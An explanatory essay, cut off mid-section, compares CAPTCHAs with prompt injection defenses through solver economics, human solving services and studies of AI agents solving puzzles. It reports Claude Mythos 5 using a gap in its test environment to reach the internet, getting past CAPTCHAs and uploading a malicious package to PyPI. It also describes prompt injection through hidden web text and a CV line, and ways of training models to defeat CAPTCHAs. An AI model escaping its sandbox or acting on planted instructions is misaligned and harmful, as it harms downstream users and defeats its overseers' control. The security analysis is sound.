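# Why CAPTCHAs survived being broken, and whether prompt injection defenses can be justified the same way

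## What is a CAPTCHA for, and why compare it with a prompt injection defense?

A CAPTCHA is an automated test that a website requires before an action such as opening an account or posting a comment. It is meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. The most familiar kind shows a distorted word and asks the visitor to type it. Websites still use CAPTCHAs widely, as Communications of the ACM's *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis* reports, although software and low-paid workers can both get past them.

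A spammer wants thousands of free email accounts because spam is profitable only in bulk and a provider can close any single account as soon as complaints arrive. Lillibridge, Abadi, Bharat and Broder, who designed an early CAPTCHA for the search engine AltaVista, explain in their patent, *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems*, that a message costs so little to send that the sender can hope for a profit even if only a small fraction of recipients respond. Free email services give out accounts at no charge and more or less anonymously. They make their money from advertising and assume, as Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues put it in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), that each user is an individual who "pays" by looking at advertisements. A program that fills in the sign-up form breaks that assumption, and in the early 2000s such programs, or bots, were opening thousands of accounts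 every minute.

A CAPTCHA on a sign-up page makes a spammer's account-creating program useless without a person to help it, so each new account again takes a bit of human attention. A spammer can still read the distorted word and sign up by hand. CAPTCHAs serve the same purpose for other actions that do harm only when repeated very often, such as posting advertisements in forums, buying up concert tickets or guessing passwords.

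### The original definition

Before the term CAPTCHA existed, Moni Naor, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute, proposed in an unpublished manuscript, *Verification of a human in the loop*, that a web service should pose a problem before it processes a request. The problem should be easy for people, but the best known programs should fail on a non-negligible share of instances. AltaVista put a working version online in 1997. It let site owners submit pages to its index, and some of them used programs to submit huge numbers of pages and push a topic up the rankings. The test generated a random string of characters, distorted it, and laid it over a confusing background such as a maze. It accepted the submission only if the visitor typed the string correctly in time. The patent suggests a limit of five minutes and a string of eight characters, which is long enough to defeat guessing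 without annoying people too much.

A group at Carnegie Mellon University coined the word CAPTCHA in 2000. It stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", after Alan Turing's proposal that a human judge should try to tell a person from a machine by conversation. In a CAPTCHA, the judge is a computer. The group's favorite example of why CAPTCHAs were needed was a November 1999 online poll in which the website Slashdot asked which graduate school was best in computer science. Slashdot recorded voters' network addresses to stop repeat voting, but students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted thousands of times anyway. Students at MIT then wrote their own, and MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, with every other school below 1,000.

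By definition, a CAPTCHA must be easy for people to solve, possible for a machine to generate and grade, and impossible for programs to solve. In *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically*, von Ahn, Blum and Langford (2004) point out the odd result that a CAPTCHA is a program that grades a test it cannot pass.

The word "Public" means that the test has to hold even against an attacker who knows exactly how it works and lacks only the random numbers used to generate the particular puzzle. The paper illustrates this with a test it introduces, which shows pictures of an object and asks what they depict. If the picture collection is public, a program can look up the answer, so the test has to distort each picture first. A test that relies on keeping the collection secret is not a CAPTCHA, even if it works well in practice.

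The formal version is in von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, in *CAPTCHA*, which the group presented to cryptographers at the Eurocrypt conference in 2003. They define the success of a person or program on a test as the probability that the test accepts them. A test is then an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it meets two conditions:

- At least a share α of people have a success greater than β.
- Anyone holding a program with success greater than η could use it to solve a problem that AI researchers agree is hard.

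Only experiments can establish the human half, and the paper acknowledges that results will differ with language and disability (a color-blind person may fail a test that depends on color). The machine half rests on a consensus among researchers, not a mathematical proof that programs must fail. The paper argues that it could hardly have a stronger basis, because the human brain is itself, mechanistically, a program that passes the test.

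The definition also leaves room for some failure. Nothing in it requires η to be zero, and the paper explains what to do when it is too high: ask again. If the best program passes one puzzle with probability 0.10, it passes two independent puzzles in a row with probability 0.01. People pay for this as well. Someone who passes each puzzle nine times out of ten passes two in a row only 81 percent of the time. The paper therefore allows a softer rule, in which the visitor faces m puzzles and has to pass more than k of them. To push both kinds of error below ε, the site needs a number of rounds on the order of

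m ≈ ln(1/ε) / (β − η)²

The number of puzzles needed depends mainly on β − η, the gap between how often people and programs solve a puzzle. If the gap halves, the test needs about four times as many puzzles, but more puzzles don't help once the gap closes.

### What a broken CAPTCHA would be good for

The designers of CAPTCHAs expected attackers to work on the AI problem behind the test, and they called this a "win-win situation". Either nobody breaks the test, and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody does, and a useful AI problem is solved. Cryptographers reason in a similar way when they show that anyone who breaks a certain cipher could also factor very large numbers. For some tests, the link between breaking the test and solving the problem is immediate. If a test asks users to name the object in a distorted picture, a program that beats it can name objects in pictures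 distorted in that way.

The claim holds only for tests with such a proof, and the group's own test on Yahoo's sign-up page had none. By the time the 2003 paper appeared, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had already written a program that passed Yahoo's test about 80% of the time. Mori and Malik regarded it as real progress in text recognition. Von Ahn and colleagues welcomed it as such in the paper, but they also urged people who attack CAPTCHAs to look for solutions that generalize. That amounts to an admission that researchers might learn very little from a program that passes by exploiting a quirk of one test. They learn nothing when a spammer pays people to type the answers. Even when an attack does advance AI, the gain goes to the research community, and the email provider still has the spam accounts.

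A less famous argument in the same paper is more useful to the provider. A CAPTCHA has to hold only for the short time between question and answer, whereas most encryption has to protect a message for years, including against programs that nobody has written yet. A new solver can't undo the sign-up attempts that the old test already blocked, and the site can switch to another kind of puzzle. Breaking a CAPTCHA therefore harms the defender only from that day until the replacement arrives, which makes the failure fairly mild.

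### Three aims that are easy to confuse

People have expected CAPTCHAs to do at least three things: tell humans from machines, prevent automated access, and limit automated access. All three already appear in the AltaVista patent.

A CAPTCHA can distinguish humans from machines perfectly and still fail to protect a site. If a spammer's program forwards each puzzle to a paid worker, the test correctly classifies the solver as human, and the program gets its account.

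Preventing automated access is the most demanding aim, since every account that a bot opens counts as a failure. The 2003 paper leans toward this aim when it discusses sites that do not want search engines to index them. It says that a request in the page's code keeps out bots that obey it, but that a site needs a CAPTCHA to guarantee that bots stay out.

Limiting automated access is a more modest goal. According to the patent, people will always be able to submit misleading pages one at a time, and the aim is only to reduce the abuse to "a manageable trickle". The patent suggests posing one puzzle for every five requests, which would spare users work while still holding programs back considerably. Motoyama and colleagues similarly describe the purpose of CAPTCHAs as limiting how far attackers can scale up by automation.

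Suppose a program tries 1,000 sign-ups a minute and passes the CAPTCHA one time in a hundred. It still opens ten accounts a minute, or 14,400 a day. The test has failed badly at preventing automated sign-ups, but it has limited them by blocking 99 percent of the attempts. Whether the rest are tolerable depends on what a spam account is worth and how quickly the provider can find and close it.

### Prompt injection

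Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots and assistants, have a weakness that raises a similar question. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a recipe on a web page. In white text on a white background, the page's author has told any AI model reading it to skip the summary and write a limerick about a duck. If the user gets a limerick, the author has carried out a prompt injection, which means he has placed text in material the model reads and the model has followed his instructions instead of the user's.

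The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, though he later credited somebody else with using the term earlier, in a tweet that May. His proposal came after Riley Goodside had shown that a sentence submitted for translation could make OpenAI's GPT-3 model print a taunt instead of translating it. Goodside then added a warning to the instructions that the text might contain tricks, but the model printed the taunt again. In his case, the hostile text came in through the input field. The CSC, the Isle of Man government's cyber security body, calls an injection indirect when the hostile text is in a web page, document or email that the model is asked to read, as in the soup recipe. The victim is then usually an innocent user who never sees the planted text.

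Prompt injection is possible because a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the content of the page as one run of text, and predicts what should come next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is harder to fix than older weaknesses that look similar. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for, say, a name. Programmers can prevent this by passing the name to the database separately, so that the database can never treat it as a command. Language models have no such separation to enforce. Developers can make injection harder by training a model to give priority to its instructions, marking outside text as data, or trying to detect attacks, but David C doubts that any of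 these measures will ever remove the problem entirely. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, on the security writer Bruce Schneier's site Schneier on Security, makes much the same judgment. It says that developers can block particular attacks once they find them, but there is always another one, and nobody knows whether an immune language model is possible.

A duck limerick is harmless, but the potential harm grows with what the assistant can do. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. If a model can also send email or call other software, he advises developers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

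### The question

A CAPTCHA is meant to tell whether a person or a program is acting, while a prompt injection defense is meant to control whose instructions a model follows. The two are similar because neither is backed by a proof that attacks must fail, and both let some attacks through. Judging whether such a defense is worth having requires three quantities.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a stated test. It is close to what von Ahn and colleagues call a program's success on a CAPTCHA. The rate depends on the test, because a defense that stops a fixed list of old attacks may do much worse against an adaptive attacker, who studies the defense and changes the attack until it works. The founding definition of a CAPTCHA assumes that the attacker knows the design.

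The payoff per success is what one successful attack is worth to the attacker, which can differ widely from what the victim loses. An attacker who tricks an assistant into deleting somebody's files may gain nothing, even if the owner loses years of work.

The marginal cost is what an attacker spends on one more attempt, excluding the one-time cost of developing the attack. Software that solves CAPTCHAs can be expensive to write, but Motoyama and colleagues put its marginal cost near zero, whereas a human worker must be paid for every puzzle.

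If p is the attack success rate, v the payoff per success and c the marginal cost, then n attempts earn the attacker on average

n × (p × v − c)

before subtracting the cost of development. A defender can lower p or raise c, and has much less influence over v. Motoyama and colleagues propose to judge CAPTCHAs in just these terms, by setting the market price of a solution against the value of what the CAPTCHA protects.

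So a defense that everyone knows will sometimes fail can still be worth keeping if failure does the defender little harm or success takes the attacker a lot of money or effort. A provider can close a spam account once it finds it, but an assistant cannot get back a confidential email it has forwarded. David C advises that systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of language models. Whether prompt injection defenses can meet either condition, and for which systems, depends on the values of the three quantities in practice.

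## How did software learn to solve CAPTCHAs?

Early automated solvers read a distorted word in two steps. They cut the picture into single characters (segmentation) and then identified each one. Motoyama and colleagues describe the second step as basic optical character recognition, the technology that turns scanned pages into text.

Designers distorted the text to make both steps difficult, but they had good reason to concentrate on segmentation. Once a program has isolated a character, it has only a few dozen possibilities to choose from, and its developer can train it on as many examples as they like. If the letters touch, or a line runs through all of them, the program can't find where one letter ends or even count the letters. If it cuts in the wrong place, it gets two shapes that aren't letters.

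Errors in the two steps also multiply. If a program separates a share s of the pictures correctly and then recognizes each of k characters with probability r, it gets the whole string right with probability

s × r^k

With eight characters and r = 0.95, a program that always separates the characters correctly solves 66 percent of the puzzles. If it separates them correctly in only 30 percent of the puzzles, it solves 20 percent.

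### Solvers for sale

Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik beat Yahoo's test for research, but spammers wanted ready-made software. Xrumer, a program that posts spam in online forums, went on sale in 2006, and its author kept adding solvers for the CAPTCHAs that forums used. Motoyama and colleagues bought a copy for $540 and confirmed that version 5.0, from October 2008, could solve the default CAPTCHAs of four major forum packages. On all but one of the CAPTCHAs they tested, Xrumer was right every time and took a second or less on a cheap netbook. The exception had noise drawn over the letters, and Xrumer took six or seven seconds and succeeded 35 percent of the time.

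Xrumer got these scores partly because its author mostly avoided the harder CAPTCHAs of companies such as Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. Motoyama and colleagues therefore also tested reCaptchaOCR, a proof-of-concept solver for reCAPTCHA, a service that supplies CAPTCHAs to other websites. It solved 30 percent of a sample of 100 puzzles from early 2008 and 18 percent of a sample from late 2009, while people solved 75 to 90 percent of such puzzles. It took 105 seconds per puzzle on a laptop, but the researchers could cut this to 12 seconds, about as fast as a person, with almost no loss of accuracy.

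### Why software lost to human labor

In computer security, the attacker usually has the easier job. A virus writer only has to produce a new variant, while the defender has to recognize it. Motoyama and colleagues point out that CAPTCHAs reverse these roles, because the website creates new puzzles and the attacker has to write a program that solves them.

Websites used this advantage. Shortly after Xrumer 5.0 came out, the makers of two of the four forum packages released versions with CAPTCHAs that it could not solve. By June 2010, Xrumer could beat the default CAPTCHA of only one major package. reCAPTCHA changed even faster. A blog reported on the solver reCaptchaOCR on December 15, 2009. By January 24, 2010, reCAPTCHA was showing a new kind of puzzle, and nobody updated the solver to handle it.

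A solver with a low success rate is also easy to notice. Many forums block a network address after five to seven failed attempts. If many spammers use the same solver, the share of correct answers across the whole site shifts within days, so the operator can tell that software is answering the puzzles. Some well-run sites keep a replacement puzzle ready for when this happens.

Motoyama and colleagues work through an example of what this does to the solver's economics. Suppose a solver costs $10,000 to develop and answers 30 percent of puzzles correctly. Its competitor is a paid worker, who costs $0.50 per 1,000 answers, or $0.0005 each. The solver has paid for itself once it has saved $10,000 in wages:

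- $10,000 / $0.0005 = 20 million correct answers
- 20 million / 0.30 ≈ 67 million attempts

At reCaptchaOCR's 18 percent success rate on the newer puzzles, the number of attempts needed to break even rises to 111 million. Even if reCAPTCHA had changed its puzzles on the last possible day in January, a solver that appeared in mid-December would have had to make about 1.7 million attempts a day to break even. At 12 seconds per attempt, 67 million attempts would take one laptop about 25 years.

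The owner of a successful solving service, whom the researchers interviewed anonymously, had reached the same conclusion from experience. He had tried software, but each new solver stopped working too soon, and he called it "a big waste of time". Xrumer's author seems to have agreed. In August 2009 he connected the program to services that employ people, so it could solve the easy CAPTCHAs itself and send the rest to the workers.

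By 2010, software was limited to CAPTCHAs that rarely changed, because a solver was expensive to write and worked on only one type of puzzle. Motoyama and colleagues acknowledged that a technological breakthrough could reverse this.

### From letters to pictures

Deep learning, in which a neural network learns from large numbers of examples, made the solvers much more accurate. As Chen, Zhai and colleagues recount in *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), deep learning made distorted text largely ineffective as a barrier, and designers moved to puzzles that require reasoning. In Google's reCAPTCHA v2, visitors see a grid of photographs and select every square with, say, a traffic light. Other vendors ask visitors to slide a jigsaw piece into place, turn a picture upright or count dice.

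Specialized programs also learned to solve picture puzzles. In 2024 Plesner and colleagues built a solver for reCAPTCHA v2's image grids using YOLO, a family of neural networks that find and label objects in photographs. Chen and colleagues describe such solvers as effective but rigid, because a new puzzle design requires substantial retraining or a new program.

Deep learning had therefore made solvers more accurate without removing the defender's main advantage. Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* that vendors could still switch to an unfamiliar variant or a new type of puzzle at very low cost.

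### A solver for unfamiliar puzzles

Vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, weaken that advantage because they can follow a puzzle's instructions without training on that puzzle. Teoh and colleagues used one to build Halligan, which they present as the first general solver for visual CAPTCHAs. For each puzzle, Halligan turns the instruction into a goal and the picture into a set of possible answers, then searches for the answer that best meets the goal. If the task is to turn a photograph upright, the possible answers are angles, and Halligan compares the rotated images.

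Teoh and colleagues report that the program Halligan solved 1,577 of 2,600 visual CAPTCHAs, or 60.7 percent, in a test with 100 puzzles from each of 26 types. Halligan used OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer the questions about the pictures. It typically took 4.5 seconds to work out an answer and 6.3 seconds to enter it, well within the range of human solving times. The researchers also ran it inside services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, where it solved 70.6 percent of previously unseen puzzles over 30 days.

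Almost half of Halligan's 1,023 failed attempts came from poor comparisons between possible answers, and more than a quarter were near misses, such as a slider a few pixels off or a count that was wrong by one. Fewer than 4 percent came from misunderstanding the instructions, so a vendor who relies on novelty alone is relying on the part of the task where Halligan failed least.

Chen and colleagues got lower rates when they ran the released version of Halligan on the same 26 types. It solved 38.7 percent on average and under 10 percent on nine types, although it solved at least one puzzle of every type but one. On seven types they generated themselves, it solved 25 percent. The 60.7 percent is therefore better read as a good result for one setup than as Halligan's usual rate. Even the lower rates count against the 2010 argument, because nobody had to write a new solver to get them.

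### Puzzles chosen to be hard

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 225 puzzles of 20 types. These agents are models that operate a web browser by looking at screenshots and then clicking, dragging or typing. Human designers or GPT-4o made the pictures because commercial CAPTCHAs are not freely available. The researchers left out distorted text and simple image classification, reasoning that simple models can already solve them.

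People solved 93.3 percent of these puzzles. The best of nine models, OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0 percent. GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 25.0 percent, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 20.0 percent, and OpenAI's o1 solved 5.0 percent. Each agent went through the 20 puzzle types once, so one puzzle changes a score by about five points. All nine models date from spring 2025 or earlier.

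Better software around the model can close part of the gap. *CaptchaAgent*, by Sun, Chen and colleagues (October 2026), reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.8 percent on the same collection, up from 25.0 percent in an ordinary browser agent. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained at least as much. The program makes the model draw a rough diagram of the scene in text characters and commit to an exact number of objects before it acts. The model then zooms in on the place it plans to click and checks whether it would make the same choice if the picture were shifted or mirrored. Without the diagram, Gemini's score drops to 29.2 percent.

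These results come from single runs with old models, and 46.8 percent is about half the human rate. But the models were the same in both conditions, so the gain of more than 20 points came from the program around them. An agent's score in an ordinary browser setup can therefore understate what an attacker could achieve with the same model and some engineering.

### What an answer costs

The solvers of 2010 were expensive to develop and cost almost nothing to run. A general model's costs are more like a paid worker's than Xrumer's. The attacker spends little to take on a new type of puzzle, but if he uses a commercial model, he pays its provider for every attempt.

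In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured this cost. They sent the pictures and instructions for 378 puzzles of 18 types from the Open CaptchaWorld collection directly to GPT-5.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two versions of Gemini 2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, without using a browser. With carefully worded instructions, GPT-5 did best, at 60.7 percent.

The models' success rates varied sharply by puzzle type. They averaged over 40 percent on eleven of the 18 types, mostly puzzles that require recognizing or matching objects. They stayed below 20 percent on six others, even with the better instructions. Those six involve counting dice, clicking icons in order, placing a dot at the end of a path, picking the largest area, selecting patches of a picture and matching a rotation.

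Retries widen the split. If a model solves a puzzle with probability p and the site allows three independent attempts, it succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)³

If a program solves each CAPTCHA with probability p, its chance of solving at least one in three independent attempts is 78 percent for p = 0.4, 94 percent for p = 0.6, and 27 percent for p = 0.1. If the attacker can keep trying, the expected cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by p. At two cents per attempt, a success costs about three cents on average when p = 0.6 and 20 cents when p = 0.1.

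The actual cost per success was under 10 cents for the easy types and 10 to 100 times higher for the six hard types. Wang, Zhu and colleagues consider the hard types too expensive to attack on a large scale, and they describe the cost of the easy types as similar to that of human solving. But their reference price for a human answer is 0.5 to 2 cents, and "under 10 cents" could mean a price in that range or one several times higher, so the study does not show that these models were cheaper than people. Model prices may also have changed since.

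The models' explanations help show why the hard types were difficult. GPT-5 often described the right procedure and then clicked in the wrong place. In one puzzle it described tracing a green path to its end, but chose a point more than 700 pixels from the target. In another it correctly explained that only the top faces of the dice counted, but answered 92 instead of 69. Sun and colleagues found similar weaknesses in their agent, which had trouble with exact counts, exact positions and clicks in a fixed order.

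### Changing the puzzle again

Wang, Zhu and colleagues used these weaknesses to redesign one of the easy puzzles. The original showed a grid of animals and required the visitor to select a certain kind, which GPT-5 did correctly more than 95 percent of the time. In the new version, the visitor has to click within 15 pixels of every visible eye of the animal. The number of eyes varies because some animals appear in profile. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none of the new puzzles, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 23.3 percent and Qwen3-VL solved 20.0 percent.

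The easy change of puzzle that defeated Xrumer can therefore still work if the new puzzle depends on something the models do badly. Unfamiliarity alone is no longer enough. Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that people find it natural to point at eyes. Sun and colleagues are more cautious about such puzzles, and warn that crowded pictures and precise pointing may disproportionately burden legitimate users.

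It is also unclear how long such a repair would last once attackers train models for it. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that generates endless puzzles of seven types with their correct answers. They gave a large model each puzzle and its answer, and had it write out reasoning that led to the answer. This produced about 150,000 worked solutions, to which they added 10,000 corrections of failed attempts. They trained Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download, on this material and some general computer tasks.

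The trained model, ReCAP, solved 84.2 percent of 1,000 new puzzles from the same generator, up from 39.3 percent before training. Its score on slider puzzles rose from 14 to 100 percent. Two newer commercial models without this training, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored 56.8 and 59.9 percent.

The model improved much less on puzzles from elsewhere. On the 26 commercial types from the Halligan test, the same training raised its average from 31.3 to 42.7 percent. Its score rose from 16 to 80 percent on a commercial slider puzzle that resembles one of the types it had practiced, but fell from 73 to 54 percent on one icon puzzle. Someone who wants to beat a particular CAPTCHA would do better to train a model on imitations of it than on a general mix of puzzles.

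In *CaptchaMind*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated eight types of puzzle modeled on those in commercial services and existing test collections. They used these to train a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rewarding it for marking the relevant parts of the picture as well as for giving the right answer. It solved 82.9 percent of new generated puzzles and 71.0 percent of real ones. Without this training, GPT-5 solved 33.6 percent of the generated puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro solved 45.8 percent.

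Three of the eight types (dice counting, ordered clicking and rotation matching) are also among the six that Wang, Zhu and colleagues found hard. The trained model solved between 72 and 88 percent of each. The comparison somewhat overstates the trained model's ability, because these versions were evidently easier. GPT-5 got 67 percent of the ordered clicks right here and only 10 percent in the earlier study. Even so, poor performance by today's general models is weak evidence that a small model cannot learn the task.

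*MirrorCAPTCHA* (Wu, Hu et al., 2026) obtained a similar result with a more realistic mix of puzzles. It identified the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 websites and weighted each type by how often a web agent would encounter it. After training on synthetic puzzles, a model with eight billion parameters, small by current standards, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model in the comparison.

Training of this kind partly undoes the reversal of roles that Motoyama and colleagues described. The designer still creates the real puzzles, but the attacker can now generate thousands of imitations and train a model on them. The attacker again has a development cost to recover before the site changes its puzzle. That cost includes writing the program that generates the imitations and getting the hardware to train the model, which for Wang, Liu and colleagues meant 16 high-end graphics processors.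 Whether the solver is worth building depends, as it did in 2010, on how many answers it can deliver while it still works and what people would charge for the same answers.

### Time limits

Tests on stored pictures don't include the time limit of a live page, where a correct answer can come too late. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reports 75 trials on Google's demonstration page for reCAPTCHA v2, each intended to include up to five puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got through in 60 percent of the trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56 percent and GPT-5 in 28 percent. GPT-5 was the strongest model in the study by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, but it came last here because many puzzles expired while it reasoned at length and repeatedly clicked and unclicked the same squares.

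Success rates were much lower per puzzle than per trial. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1 percent of the grids that stayed the same, 21.2 percent of those that replaced a picture after each click, and none of those in which one object stretched across several squares. Roundtable sells systems for verifying that visitors are human, so it has a commercial interest in how CAPTCHAs perform, and 25 trials per model is a small sample. The timeouts are still useful evidence, because better image recognition would not prevent them.

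### The newest models

Most of these tests used models well behind the best ones of autumn 2026. The evidence on two recent models is anecdotal and conflicting.

One of them comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 the company tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, a restricted-access model, and left a gap in the test environment that let the model reach the open internet. According to Capelouto's *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (2026), the model met a CAPTCHA when it tried to register an account on PyPI, the public index of Python software. It planned to upload a malicious package there that users of the target system might download.

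Anthropic published the transcript in September. TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHAs, just like you* describes how the model failed to type five letters correctly, failed a puzzle with pictures of crocodiles, and then got one with frogs. The model went over the same pictures so many times that one puzzle expired, and it had trouble noticing that another had opened in a new window.

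Mythos 5 eventually passed, although many headlines mentioned only its failure. According to TechRadar, it succeeded once it moved between steps fast enough to finish within the time limit. So at least part of its trouble was speed rather than recognition, as it had been for GPT-5. Infobae's *Anthropic revela el punto débil de sus agentes de IA rebeldes* (2026) adds that the model later failed a slider puzzle while trying to obtain a phone number.

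In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) contrasts the Anthropic transcript with reports, "none of them official", that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", Neal Agarwal's browser game parodying CAPTCHAs. He concludes that it is hard to know what to believe.

Neither anecdote provides an attack success rate. The Anthropic transcript covers one model's encounter with a few puzzles during a task that wasn't meant to measure CAPTCHA solving, and it can't show how Mythos 5 would do with a better program around it or with training on the puzzle. The reports about Astra concern a game, which a player may finish after failing each level many times, whereas a commercial CAPTCHA can limit attempts, expire and change. Neither case shows how much a successful answer cost, which a spammer who needs thousands of accounts would have to know.

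Mythos 5 needed only one account. The puzzles delayed it for hours, but it eventually uploaded the package. TechRadar reports that 15 entities downloaded the package before Anthropic discovered the problem and notified them.

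## How do paid solving services work, and what do they charge?

In 2010 a spammer who could not find working software could buy CAPTCHA answers from people instead. Motoyama and colleagues followed one such purchase by a program that opened Gmail accounts in bulk. The program copied the CAPTCHA picture from Google's sign-up page and sent it to a solving service, a business that returns answers for a fee. The service passed the picture to a second website, where workers logged in and waited for puzzles. A worker typed the letters, and the answer went back through both websites to the program, which entered it on Google's form.

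The customer paid the service $2 per 1,000 answers, or a fifth of a cent each, and the worker got half of that. The other half went to servers, profit and sometimes a commission for whoever wrote the spam program. The anonymous service owner the researchers interviewed said that these programmers brought in most of his revenue. About half of his revenue was profit, and a tenth went to servers and bandwidth. His workers and software partners shared the remaining 40 percent.

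*Typer vs. CAPTCHA* (2019) also describes separate websites for customers and workers. It adds that some puzzles reach workers as data-entry jobs on ordinary freelancing sites.

Attackers have also tried to get answers for free. Koobface, a network of infected computers, showed the computers' owners a CAPTCHA to solve, disguised as a Microsoft maintenance task. Motoyama and colleagues doubted that such tricks mattered much, because people notice the interruptions and get annoyed.

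### Why a new puzzle doesn't stop people

A new type of puzzle could immediately make solving software useless, but it does much less to stop human workers. A CAPTCHA has to be easy enough for a site's customers to solve, so paid workers can solve it too. Making it harder for the workers also makes it harder for the customers.

On December 8, 2009, Microsoft began using a CAPTCHA called Asirra on its Club Bing site. Visitors had to pick out the cats from twelve photographs of cats and dogs. Five weeks later, one solving service was selling Asirra answers at $4 per 1,000, double its usual price. Motoyama and colleagues bought some and found that 46.5 percent were right. The median answer took 39 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for the service's ordinary puzzles.

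Workers need time to adjust to a new puzzle. The researchers also made their own version of Asirra and sent it to the services without warning. Workers at the most expensive service averaged 39.9 percent correct over 12 days and improved during that time, but most of the other services stayed below 7 percent. A new puzzle can therefore make answers more expensive and less accurate for a while, but it can't stop services from selling them for long if there is demand.

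### What the services delivered in 2010

Motoyama and colleagues bought CAPTCHA answers from eight services from September 2009 to February 2010. Two charged $1 per 1,000 answers, one charged $2, four charged between $5 and $6.60, and one charged $20. Every five minutes, the researchers sent each service a puzzle from reCAPTCHA or one of 25 popular websites. They had no answer key, so they counted the most common answer across the services as correct. A manual check of about 1,000 puzzles showed that this method was wrong in just over 8 percent of cases, so the accuracy figures are approximate.

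Seven of the eight services got 86 to 89 percent right, and the eighth about 80 percent. The median answer took 14 seconds, and three quarters arrived within 20 seconds, well before most websites would end the session. Accuracy varied far more between puzzles than between services. The median error rate was 5 percent on PayPal's CAPTCHA and 57 percent on that of Youku, a Chinese video site, possibly because workers had seen Youku's less often.

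Paying more improved accuracy and speed surprisingly little. The least accurate service charged $6.50, while both $1 services got about 87 percent right. The $20 service had the fastest median time, 9.4 seconds, but one of the $1 services took 9.6 seconds when the researchers offered it slightly more for priority. Expensive services seem to have survived partly because makers of spam programs built them in and took a share of the revenue. When an independent developer wrote an add-on that connected one such program to a cheaper service, its users' costs fell by more than 90 percent. Two of the eight services, both among the more expensive, closed during the study.

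To measure capacity, Motoyama and colleagues sent five services as many puzzles as they could handle, or as many as the research budget allowed. The largest solved 27 to 41 puzzles a second, which implies that at least 400 to 500 people were working at that moment. Two others managed about 15 a second, and the last two managed eight and four. At those rates, the five together would solve roughly six million puzzles a day, but the researchers put the whole industry's capacity on the order of a million. The higher figure may be an overestimate because the tests were too short to show how capacity changes in quiet hours, and because error messages suggested that one of the five was reselling the work of another.

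Customers could bid for priority at busy times. At one service, raising the bid from $2 to $5 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs increased the rate from 8 to 18 answers a second. The researchers saw no matching rise in workers' pay and concluded that the service kept all the extra money as profit.

### Who the workers were and what they earned

Workers' pay fell quickly as the trade grew. Job advertisements on one freelancing site offered up to $10 per 1,000 answers in 2007, $1.50 by mid-2008 and $1 by mid-2009. In 2010, $0.75 was common, and some workers got $0.50. Anyone with an internet connection could do the work, so recruiting shifted from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam, where people would accept less. Motoyama and colleagues found far more people seeking this work than jobs on the freelancing forums they looked at.

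A worker who takes 10 to 13 seconds per puzzle and never waits for the next one could solve about 280 to 360 an hour. At $0.50 to $1 per 1,000, that worker would earn between 14 and 36 cents an hour. Krebs on Security likewise described the workers in 2010 as earning pennies per hour. One service published the earnings of its 100 best-paid workers. Their average monthly earnings were $106.31 in early December 2009 and had dropped to $47.32 by January 1, after the service cut its bonuses. Motoyama and colleagues compared these sums to the wages of low-income textile workers in Asia.

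The researchers tried to find out where the workers lived by showing them three digits written as words, in each of 21 languages, and asking for the numerals. A typical worker can copy Roman letters without understanding them, but has to know some Spanish to turn "uno, dos, tres" into 123. Average accuracy dropped to 39 percent even in English, and was 34 to 35 percent in Chinese, 14 percent in Spanish and 9 percent in Russian. The researchers included Klingon, invented for *Star Trek*, as a control, and workers at the $20 service got two of those puzzles right. The workers may have figured out how the puzzles were built, so a correct answer doesn't necessarily show that someone spoke the language.

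Another puzzle asked workers, in 14 languages, to enter the current time. The most common response was to copy out the instruction instead. Of the 1,583 who gave a time, 78 percent matched China's time zone, about 6 percent matched India's and 3 percent matched Eastern Europe's. Both tests point to a large Chinese workforce and smaller groups elsewhere, but the time test counts only the tenth of responses that followed the instruction.

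More recent evidence on pay is thin. *How Secure is Your Website* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found one service that published what it paid workers, which was $0.26 per 1,000 correct answers for distorted text and $1 per 1,000 for picture puzzles. The service charged customers $1 per 1,000 text answers, so workers received about a quarter of the price. Picture puzzles pay more but take longer. At 20 to 40 seconds each, the normal response time in that study, a worker would earn 9 to 18 cents an hour. The researchers also tracked the number of workers at another service for a day. It dropped between 18:00 and midnight UTC, which they attributed to workers in Southeast Asia sleeping.

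### What customers want to get into

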